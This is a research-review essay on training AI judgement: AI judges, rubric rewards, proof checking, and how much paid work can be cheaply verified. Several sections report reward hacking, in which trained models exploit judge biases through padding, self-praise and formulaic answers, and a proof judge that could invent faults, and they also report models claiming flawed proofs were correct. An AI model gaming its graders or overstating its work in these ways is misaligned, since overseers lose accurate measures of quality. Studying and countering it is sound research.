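*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tests whether models can predict which approaches will do well. Instead of asking experts, it measures a paper's value by its citation velocity, the rate at which it gathers citations. A paper that helps other researchers should gather citations quickly, but so should a paper on a fashionable topic or by a famous team.

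### Limits that more compute might not remove

Even if larger pretraining has improved judgement so far, it could reach a ceiling. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people develop taste by choosing what to work on and living with the results, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts what others have written. It compares this to an experiment by Held and Hein, who raised pairs of kittens in the same surroundings, with one kitten walking around while the other rode in a small carriage that moved with it. Only the kittens that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement.

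On this view, pretraining fills a model with other people's opinions, and later training can sharpen those opinions but cannot easily produce a new one. The essay argues that this limit is serious because great taste includes being able to reject what a whole field believes, as Einstein did when he gave up universal time.

The kitten experiment shows that acting matters for learning to move, which is very different from choosing research projects. The essay also reports evidence against a firm ceiling. Later training barely changes a model's weights, but it greatly changes the model's behaviour and adds new abilities, such as recognising text the model wrote.

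A shortage of high-quality text may also limit further scaling, according to Epoch AI. Amodei told Patel that models need trillions of words where people need far fewer, and suggested that pretraining partly plays the role that evolution played for humans. Expert judgement is a small part of what people write, and much of it is never written down. A scientist who drops an idea after a minute's thought, for example, rarely records why.

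OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team expects to get more from existing text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes them predicting a series of 10% or 20% gains in data efficiency. Matching the effect of ten times as much text would take about 24 gains of 10%, or 13 of 20%.

Companies can also have models write new training text. A smaller model could pick up some of a larger model's judgement this way. But the text a model writes will contain no better judgement than the model already has, unless something able to judge the text picks out the best of it.

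## Can AI judges make open-ended work trainable?

An AI judge is a model that scores other models' outputs. If a judge could score a treatment plan as reliably as a mathematics answer can be checked against an answer key, developers could train models on such work directly, instead of hoping that judgement carries over from checkable tasks or comes with larger pretraining. In experiments so far, training against a judge improves answers until the model starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. A more accurate judge delays this, but harder tasks need more accurate judges.

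### How a judge's score trains a model

Most methods repeat the same cycle:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one request, often 16.
2. The judge scores each answer. It can mark the answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, or compare answers and choose the better one.
3. The training program calculates how far each score is from the group's average. A common formula is (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *R* is the answer's score and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.
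4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
5. Developers retrain or replace the judge as the model's answers change. Many experiments leave this step out.

Since only differences in score within a group count, a judge's errors do harm only if they favour some answers over others. Marking every answer equally harshly is harmless, but if the judge gives extra credit for length, the model will learn to write longer answers.

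Training with an answer key uses the simplest rubric, whose only criterion is that the answer matches the key. A longer rubric can give partial credit, which helps on hard tasks, where a pass-or-fail check may reject every attempt. As Douglas told Patel, a model has to earn a reward at least sometimes to learn.

### Marking against a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, a capable model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then judged the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

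One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending the right dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In one version of the method, these are weighted 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so a perfect answer earns 5.3 points. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion earns 4.3 points, or 81%. An answer that gives only the formula and the right dose earns 2 points, or 38%, though a doctor would presumably prefer it to the one with the wrong dose.

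Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, which lets it treat a wrong dose as decisive. They compared several ways of training the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote criteria for. These are the scores on 1,000 conversations that they kept out of training:

| Training | Score (%) |
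|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge gives a mark with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubrics by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |

GPT-4o mini also marked the final tests in the main experiments, so some of the gains there may come from learning what this particular judge scores highly. GPQA avoids this problem because it is a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than models trained with unguided marks.

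Much of the benefit depended on reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without them produced barely better results than showing the judge the reference answer. Reference answers are privileged information in Kim's sense, and Kim suggests giving learned judges the same information that human checkers use. Judges can be given reference answers for questions somebody has already answered well, but not for unsolved research problems.

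### Judges that write their own criteria

A general judge would work out for itself what makes a good answer to each request. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built one in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). Their judge reads a request and the answers to it, writes the principles that should apply, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. They trained it on existing data about which answers were best, with a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the top score and −1 when it didn't.

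Writing out its reasoning lets the judge produce several different opinions of the same answers. Liu and colleagues had it judge each set of answers 32 times and added up the scores. They also trained a second model to discard the less reliable half of the critiques. The judge's average score across several benchmarks was 69.9 with one attempt and 71.0 with 32. Adding the second model raised it to 72.8. GPT-4o scored 71.3. A version of the judge trained without writing principles scored 67.5 with one attempt.

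These gains are small, and on a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers, the judge scored 63.2, while a simpler reward model of the same size, which outputs only a number, scored 66.7. The benchmarks also use answers that other models had already written. A judge could do well on them and still fail once a model starts learning from its scores. Liu and colleagues did not test this and left it to future work.

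Companies have since adopted similar judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek also used a judge that writes out its reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, in the company's own comparison, the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 66% of 527 requests for reports in Chinese. This suggests that training with judges is compatible with strong writing, but DeepSeek changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

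### Checking written proofs

Proofs are a good test of whether a judge can work without a reference answer. Many proof problems have no final number to check against an answer key, and even when there is one, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. In late 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a judge for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language (*DeepSeekMath-V2*).

Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete). The judge learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so it could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The second model's average rating of the judge's reports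 rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The judge's score then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. About a quarter of the reward depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof, so the model scored higher by admitting a fault than by hiding it. Before this training, models tended to claim that their proofs were correct even when the judge easily found errors.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the judge. They ran it many times on each new proof and had the second model check any faults it reported. If enough of these reports held up, the proof received a low score, and if none did, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

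The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the AI judge's opinion. The results are some of the best evidence that a model can learn from a judge on work that no program can check. But proofs are a crisp task, because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so the results are weaker evidence that the method works on fuzzy tasks.

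AI judges can struggle even with proofs when the math is research-level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on 21 proofs. Three ordinary checkers repeatedly accepted flawed proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. A stricter checker that examined each step caught all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

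Making a judge stricter is not enough by itself. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models could find most errors when prompted to look for them, but some of these prompts made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Judges can also be too lenient. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which its checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The checker was wrong in 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

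### When good answers are rare

How much we can trust a judge's approval also depends on how many of the answers are good. Suppose that a share *p* of answers is good, and that the judge accepts good answers at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate *f*. The share of accepted answers that are good is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Take a judge that accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If 20% of the answers are good, 83% of those it accepts are good:

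(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

If only 1% of the answers are good, the same judge is right about only 16% of those it accepts:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The judge hasn't become worse. There are simply so many more bad answers that the 5% it wrongly accepts outnumber the good ones.

If the judge accepted every good answer, the share of accepted answers that are good would rise only from 16% to 17%. To get back to 83%, the judge would have to accept 0.2% of bad answers instead of 5%. Harder tasks generally have fewer good answers, so they need a judge that accepts bad ones less often.

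The same effect occurs with fabricated citations, where the fakes are the rare items. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if about 2% of citations are fabricated, a realistic rate for academic venues, only about 16% of the citations flagged by the best independent AI checker are actually fabricated.

Open research problems can have similarly low success rates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI, followed by expert review, on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. It classified 13 as addressed, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. If a judge with the error rates above had screened one answer to each of the 700, with 13 correct, it would have accepted about 12 correct answers and 34 wrong ones. Mathematicians could sort through those 46 answers, but a training run would reward all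 of them, including the wrong ones.

Training has another problem when good answers are rare. If 20% of answers are good, a group of 16 contains at least one good answer 97% of the time. If 1% are good, only 15% of groups contain one. In the other 85%, the answer with the best score is a bad one, and training makes that answer more likely. This does less harm if the scores reflect differences in quality between bad answers, as partial credit is meant to ensure.

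Developers can reduce the problem by starting with tasks the model often gets right and moving to harder ones as it improves. They could also require approval from two judges. If both had the error rates above and made mistakes independently, the share of accepted answers that were good would rise from 16% to about 78%, but it would stay at 16% if they made the same mistakes. If a fifth of the bad answers that fool one judge would fool any judge, 1% of all bad answers would pass any number of checks, and about half of the accepted answers would still be bad.

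It is also hard to prove that a judge is exact enough. Catching 10 flawed proofs out of 10 is encouraging, but a checker that misses a quarter of flawed proofs would still do this about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a judge accepts fewer than 0.2% of bad answers, researchers would need to test it on about 1,500 bad answers and have it reject all of them.

### How training wears out a judge

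The calculations so far treat the judge's error rates as fixed, but the model's answers change during training in response to the scores. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, answers with that mistake score well and become more common, so *f* rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI judge's score, like a human rater's, into true quality, bias and random noise. Training raises the total through whichever part is easiest to increase. Early on, a model with obvious faults can gain a lot by fixing them, so quality and score rise together. Once the easy improvements run out, appealing to the judge's bias may be the easiest way to raise the score further. Quality can then fall as padding or self-praise replaces useful content.

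In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern for learned reward models. They trained against one reward model and used another, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as training continued.

Judges that use rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's marks peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's marks on the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's marks fell about 22 points from their peak.

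If one judge were more generous by a constant amount, the two curves would have stayed the same distance apart, but one rose while the other fell. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the answers did. They note that the model's answers became more uniform and formulaic late in training, which they take as another sign that it was exploiting the judge.

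Wang and colleagues removed some of this uncertainty by planting a known bias. They added a bonus to a judge's score when an answer had a particular feature, such as explicit self-praise, and also tracked the score without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. In one experiment, ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that favoured self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

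### What a more accurate judge fixes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better judge solves the problem. They trained the same model separately against two judges, GPT-4o mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the judges with a reference panel of three leading models. GPT-4o mini disagreed with the panel's majority on about 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of each.

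Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly counted as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

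But a model can also exploit the rubric itself, even when it is trained with the stronger judge. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

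About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This is a natural result of writing rubrics in advance, since it is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention but hard to predict every way an answer could mislead. Adding penalties may not be simple. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the model's score, and suggested that AI-written pitfalls may be too vague to help.

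### Keeping the judge useful for longer

One defence is to vary what the judge rewards. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always earn a high mark. On science questions, leaving out about half raised the average mark the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. Gains on medical questions were at most 3 points. The model's best mark during training barely changed, so this defence mainly slows the decline.

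If several criteria in a rubric cover nearly the same thing, a trick can still earn marks when one of them is left out. For example, when a requirement appears three times and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three will be missing only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's marks further.

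Another defence is to stop training before the decline begins, but the training judge's scores don't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of when the panel's marks peaked. Stopping there avoids the decline but gives up any further improvement, so the judge's accuracy still limits how much the model can learn.

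Developers can also combine several reward models, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions with rubrics worked better than either alone. Shao and colleagues go furthest by retraining the judge on the model's newest answers, which can correct the judge's errors that the model has learned to exploit. But this method needs a reliable way to label those answers.

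### Do judges improve along with the models?

Optimists expect each new generation of models to supply better judges, so that judges keep up with the models they train. Some evidence supports this. GPT-5 disagreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 7% of criteria, while GPT-4o mini disagreed more than twice as often on medical questions and more than three times as often on scientific ones. Training with the stronger judge also cut the decline in overall quality by more than half.

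The DeepSeek proof experiment is important evidence because its judge and its proof writer were versions of the same model. In most of the rubric experiments, a small model learned from a judge that was probably more capable. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to act as judge, so it needs a judge that is useful without being more capable than the model in training. Shao and colleagues argue that such a judge can work because checking whether a reported fault is real is easier than finding the fault, as Christiano argued about security holes.

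The opposing view is that a judge similar to the model will share its blind spots. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a false step would go undetected if both the model proposing it and the model checking it believed it. The results from Mahmoud and colleagues give some reason to worry. The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made almost the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A model trained with the stronger judge could therefore still learn to write answers that trigger these mistakes.

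Shared blind spots also make exploitation harder to detect. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, down from 33.3 after ordinary training. Yet its score on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge grades, rose from 8.5 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the exploitative habits happened to match that judge's preferences.

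Human experts can calibrate the judges, but only as far as the experts agree. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with one another. Closer agreement would be hard to measure, and on a hard-to-supervise task it might mean copying the experts' errors. Most models did no better than chance in the *TASTE* test of research proposals. If a judge accepts good and bad proposals at the same rate (*t* = *f*), the share of good proposals among those it accepts is still *p*, so its decisions give no information.

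Whether judges keep up will probably depend on whether people or other models can confirm a mistake once somebody points it out. They can confirm a gap in a proof, so a judge can learn from the errors it missed. They may be unable to confirm that an experiment on one AI system doesn't apply to a more capable one, because reviewers can disagree about that objection as much as about the original claim. Questions that most experts got wrong at the time could be used to test judges as well as carry-over. If newer judges catch errors that those experts missed, judges are improving even where experts have blind spots. If they mainly catch errors the experts already recognised, better judges will change little about hard-to-supervise work.

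## How much paid work can be checked cheaply?

If AI judges stay unreliable on hard tasks, the work that people and programs can already check cheaply matters more. Nobody has a single figure for how much of it there is, partly because the answer depends on the unit. If an accountant's job consists of ten tasks, and a program can cheaply check seven that together take up a quarter of the week, then 70% of the job is cheap to check by number of tasks, but only 25% by hours or wages. If we count only jobs that are cheap to check from end to end, the accountant's job doesn't count.

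The answer also depends on what "cheap" means. A program can run a set of tests in seconds, and a client can see at a glance that a logo has the wrong name on it. An expert may need two hours to review a legal memo, which is much less time than it takes to write one, but far too long to repeat for each of a million attempts in a training run. A business that only wants to use AI's work can therefore accept much slower checks than a developer who wants to train on it.

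### Rating tasks by how well AI could learn them

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks that people in each occupation perform. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, used an AI model to rate 17,951 of these tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a human body, 43.9% of the total, automatically scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how firmly anyone can verify the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives. If *S* is a task's average rating, its index is

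100 × (*S* − 1) / 9

Data entry keyers had the highest average index, 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, and construction averaged 8. The average for all occupations was 29, which suggests that tasks done on a computer average roughly 50, since so many of the others score zero. Verification was one of the two lowest-rated features.

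The index combines verification with other ratings, so these numbers don't measure the share of work that can be checked. A task rated 2 for verification and 9 for everything else has an index of 79, higher than the average for data entry. Such cases are probably unusual, because the ratings tend to rise and fall together. Two other AI models ranked occupations similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, though all three could make the same errors about what a job involves.

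The newer index agrees closely overall with an older one that rates whether a language model could halve the time a task takes (a correlation of 0.91), largely because both give physical work low scores. Among tasks that can be done on a computer, the correlation falls to 0.38. The indices differ most on research, engineering and writing, where AI can save time but its output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

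Occupations that score above the median on the older index and below the median on the new one account for 5.4% of the positions studied. Their average salary is $122,970, compared with $93,783 overall, so they receive about 7.1% of the pay. Chief executives hold nearly half of these positions. Work that AI can help with but that would be hard for it to learn therefore makes up a larger share of pay than of jobs.

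### What expert checking costs

For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into test tasks. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled finished work from the AI and the professional. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as at least as good as the professional's.

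Each comparison took experts more than an hour on average, and they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The grader came close to the experts' own rate of agreement mainly because the experts weren't very consistent.

The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, while reviewing an AI's work took an expert 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, or in roughly four and a half minutes. But someone still has to review it and redo the task if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time a person needs and *w* the chance that the AI's work is good enough, the expected time is

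*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Letting the model try again until the expert is satisfied raises the speedup to 1.39 times. A win rate of 80% would make the work about twice as fast, and even a model that always succeeded would make it only about 3.6 times as fast if the review still took 109 minutes.

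Under this formula, if the model's own time is negligible, trying AI first saves time only when *R*/*H*, the review time as a share of the task's usual time, is smaller than *w*, the AI's success rate. In GDPval, reviewing took 27% of the usual time and GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so trying it first would have made the experts slower.

These estimates may overstate the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues based review time on graders who were seeing a task for the first time, and people should get faster with practice. They also left out the time supervisors often spend reviewing professionals' work. On the other hand, they didn't count the cost of serious mistakes that a reviewer misses.

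### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 complete projects bought mostly from freelancers, such as architectural designs and animations. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

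The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the highest score was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

By the test above, a client who tries an AI with a 2.5% success rate on an 11.5-hour project saves time only if checking the result takes less than about 17 minutes. At a 16.1% success rate, the limit rises to about 1 hour and 50 minutes. As AI improves, more of its work therefore becomes worth checking, even if checking gets no faster.

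Mazeika and colleagues use human evaluators because they think current systems can't judge such varied work automatically. They had tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but work could meet the requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Trained evaluators could judge a whole project fairly quickly. Many freelance projects therefore seem easy for a person to check but not for a program.

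The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but they rejected almost everything, so they would have agreed about that often by chance, as with the NeurIPS spotlight papers.

The index also leaves out much of the work that is hardest to check. Mazeika and colleagues started with 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped 21. They excluded work that requires waiting to see the result, such as improving a website's position in search results, as well as physical work and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which a client who uses AI instead of hiring someone would not have.

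Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions. Much of a professional's work is deciding what the task should be. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

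### A model in which checking limits growth

Economists have begun to ask what happens to the whole economy when AI can produce work faster than people can check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) In words, their formulas are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
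- cost to verify = reviewer's pay × delay before errors show / reviewer's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. Hiring a more experienced reviewer doesn't always lower that cost either, since one with twice the experience and three times the pay makes checking 50% more expensive.

In the model, AI takes on a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People check the result only if checking costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. The two conditions divide work into four zones. The percentages here are invented to show how the model behaves:

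| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 40% | Runaway Risk Zone: 20% |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 10% | Pure Tacit Zone: 30% |

Only AI work in the Safe Industrial Zone adds to useful output. If computing became cheap enough for AI to do every task, the safe share of tasks would rise from 40% to 50%, while the share that AI did without an affordable check would rise from 20% to 50%. Further progress in AI would not expand the safe share unless checking also became cheaper.

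Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. In the table it is 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. This understates the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't affordably check, which is 20%, because the gap also subtracts the 10% of tasks that people can check but AI can't yet do cheaply.

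The model fits the early pattern of adoption, in which AI spread first through chat, images and short pieces of code that people can check in seconds. But Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how large the zones are, and their results depend heavily on two assumptions. First, they count any check that becomes a routine measurement, such as an automated software test, as part of production. "Verification" therefore means only the checking that still needs human judgement, so it is unsurprising that people limit it. Second, they assume that unchecked AI work uses up resources and contributes nothing to output, although a report that nobody checks may still be right.

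### Software companies produce code faster than people review it

Software is the best place to look for this bottleneck, since AI is most advanced there and developers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer one year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of finished software releases by only 30%.

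Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by treating software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that these two inputs are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean they are useful only in fixed proportions. If the two inputs started with equal weight and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited AI output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only about 26%.

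Checking is only part of that human effort. Developers also have to test and polish a product and work out what customers want. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes Demirer saying that some bottlenecks are technical or mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Demand may also be a limit, since the number of new apps rose in several app stores but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study therefore shows that something after coding holds back output, but not how much of that is review.

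*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of code review among 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to a product. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a smaller increase of about 46% to AI itself, after allowing for company-wide changes.

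The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

If those starting shares apply to the same early-2025 period as the volume figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

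AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The paper also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests receive no review.

### The limit on speed-up

Suppose that AI does a share *s* of a job *k* times faster and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

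1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the job could be at most 5 times faster.

Checking can lower this limit. If reviewing the AI's work adds 10% of the original time, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.6, and it can't exceed 3.3 however fast the AI is. GDPval is an extreme case in which AI does the whole task and only a review remains. That review takes 27% of the original time, so the limit is about 3.7.

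The formula can be applied to the GitHub results for a rough estimate. If commits became 2.8 times faster and releases only 1.3 times faster, the accelerated work would have been about 36% of the effort behind a release. This assumes that developers kept working the same hours and that commits measure the speed of the accelerated part, neither of which is certain.

The share *s* usually matters more than the speed *k*. In the example where AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, making AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Making half of the remaining work suitable for AI, so that *s* becomes 90%, raises it to 5.3 without faster AI. This gives companies a strong incentive to change the work so that AI can do more of it.

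The formula describes one job done in sequence by the same people. A company that hires more reviewers can finish sooner than the formula implies, though at a higher cost. A limit of 5 still allows a large gain, since few technologies have made workers across an economy five times as productive in a short time.

### Making work checkable

People can make more work checkable, as in Wei's example of writing tests before writing code. Instruments do the same for power plants by constantly recording whether the plant is running properly. For that reason, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate plant operators as highly suitable for reinforcement learning, even though most earlier indexes did not consider the job exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect AI to help measure activities that nobody could measure before.

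Patwardhan and colleagues tried a small version of this. They told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting its work. This eliminated a fault that had produced black squares in more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred the model's work only 5 percentage points more often. Checking the layout did little to improve the parts of the work that depend on judgement, which is also where the detailed marking lists for freelance projects fell short.

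Redesign also has a fixed cost. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on an automatic check that replaces an $86 expert review, the average cost in GDPval. It breaks even after about 580 tasks. An insurer that handles thousands of similar claims would recover the money quickly, while a firm that plans one merger a year never would. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink make the same point about practice environments for AI, which pay off only for tasks that people perform often enough.

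Demirer suggests reorganising instead, with smaller teams and more people working on the later stages of development. This gives people more time to check the work, but doesn't make it easier to check.

### Living with unchecked work

Companies can also check less. Even before AI spread through the company that He and colleagues studied, 11% of pull requests received no human review and about half were approved without a written comment. As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against Catalini and colleagues' assumption that unchecked AI work contributes nothing, but it is limited. The follow-up covered only 7 to 14 days and could not detect security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. AI systems had also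 reviewed most of the changes, so the work was not entirely unchecked.

Whether skipping a check makes sense depends on what a mistake would cost. In GDPval, experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 fell short in about 61% of comparisons, so this is roughly 2% of everything it produced. If an $86 review caught every such case, it would pay for itself whenever a catastrophe cost more than about $4,300:

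$86 / 0.02 = $4,300

A formatting mistake in an internal presentation costs far less than that, and a wrong diagnosis can cost far more. Reviews also catch ordinary errors, which lowers the threshold, but they miss some catastrophic ones, which raises it.

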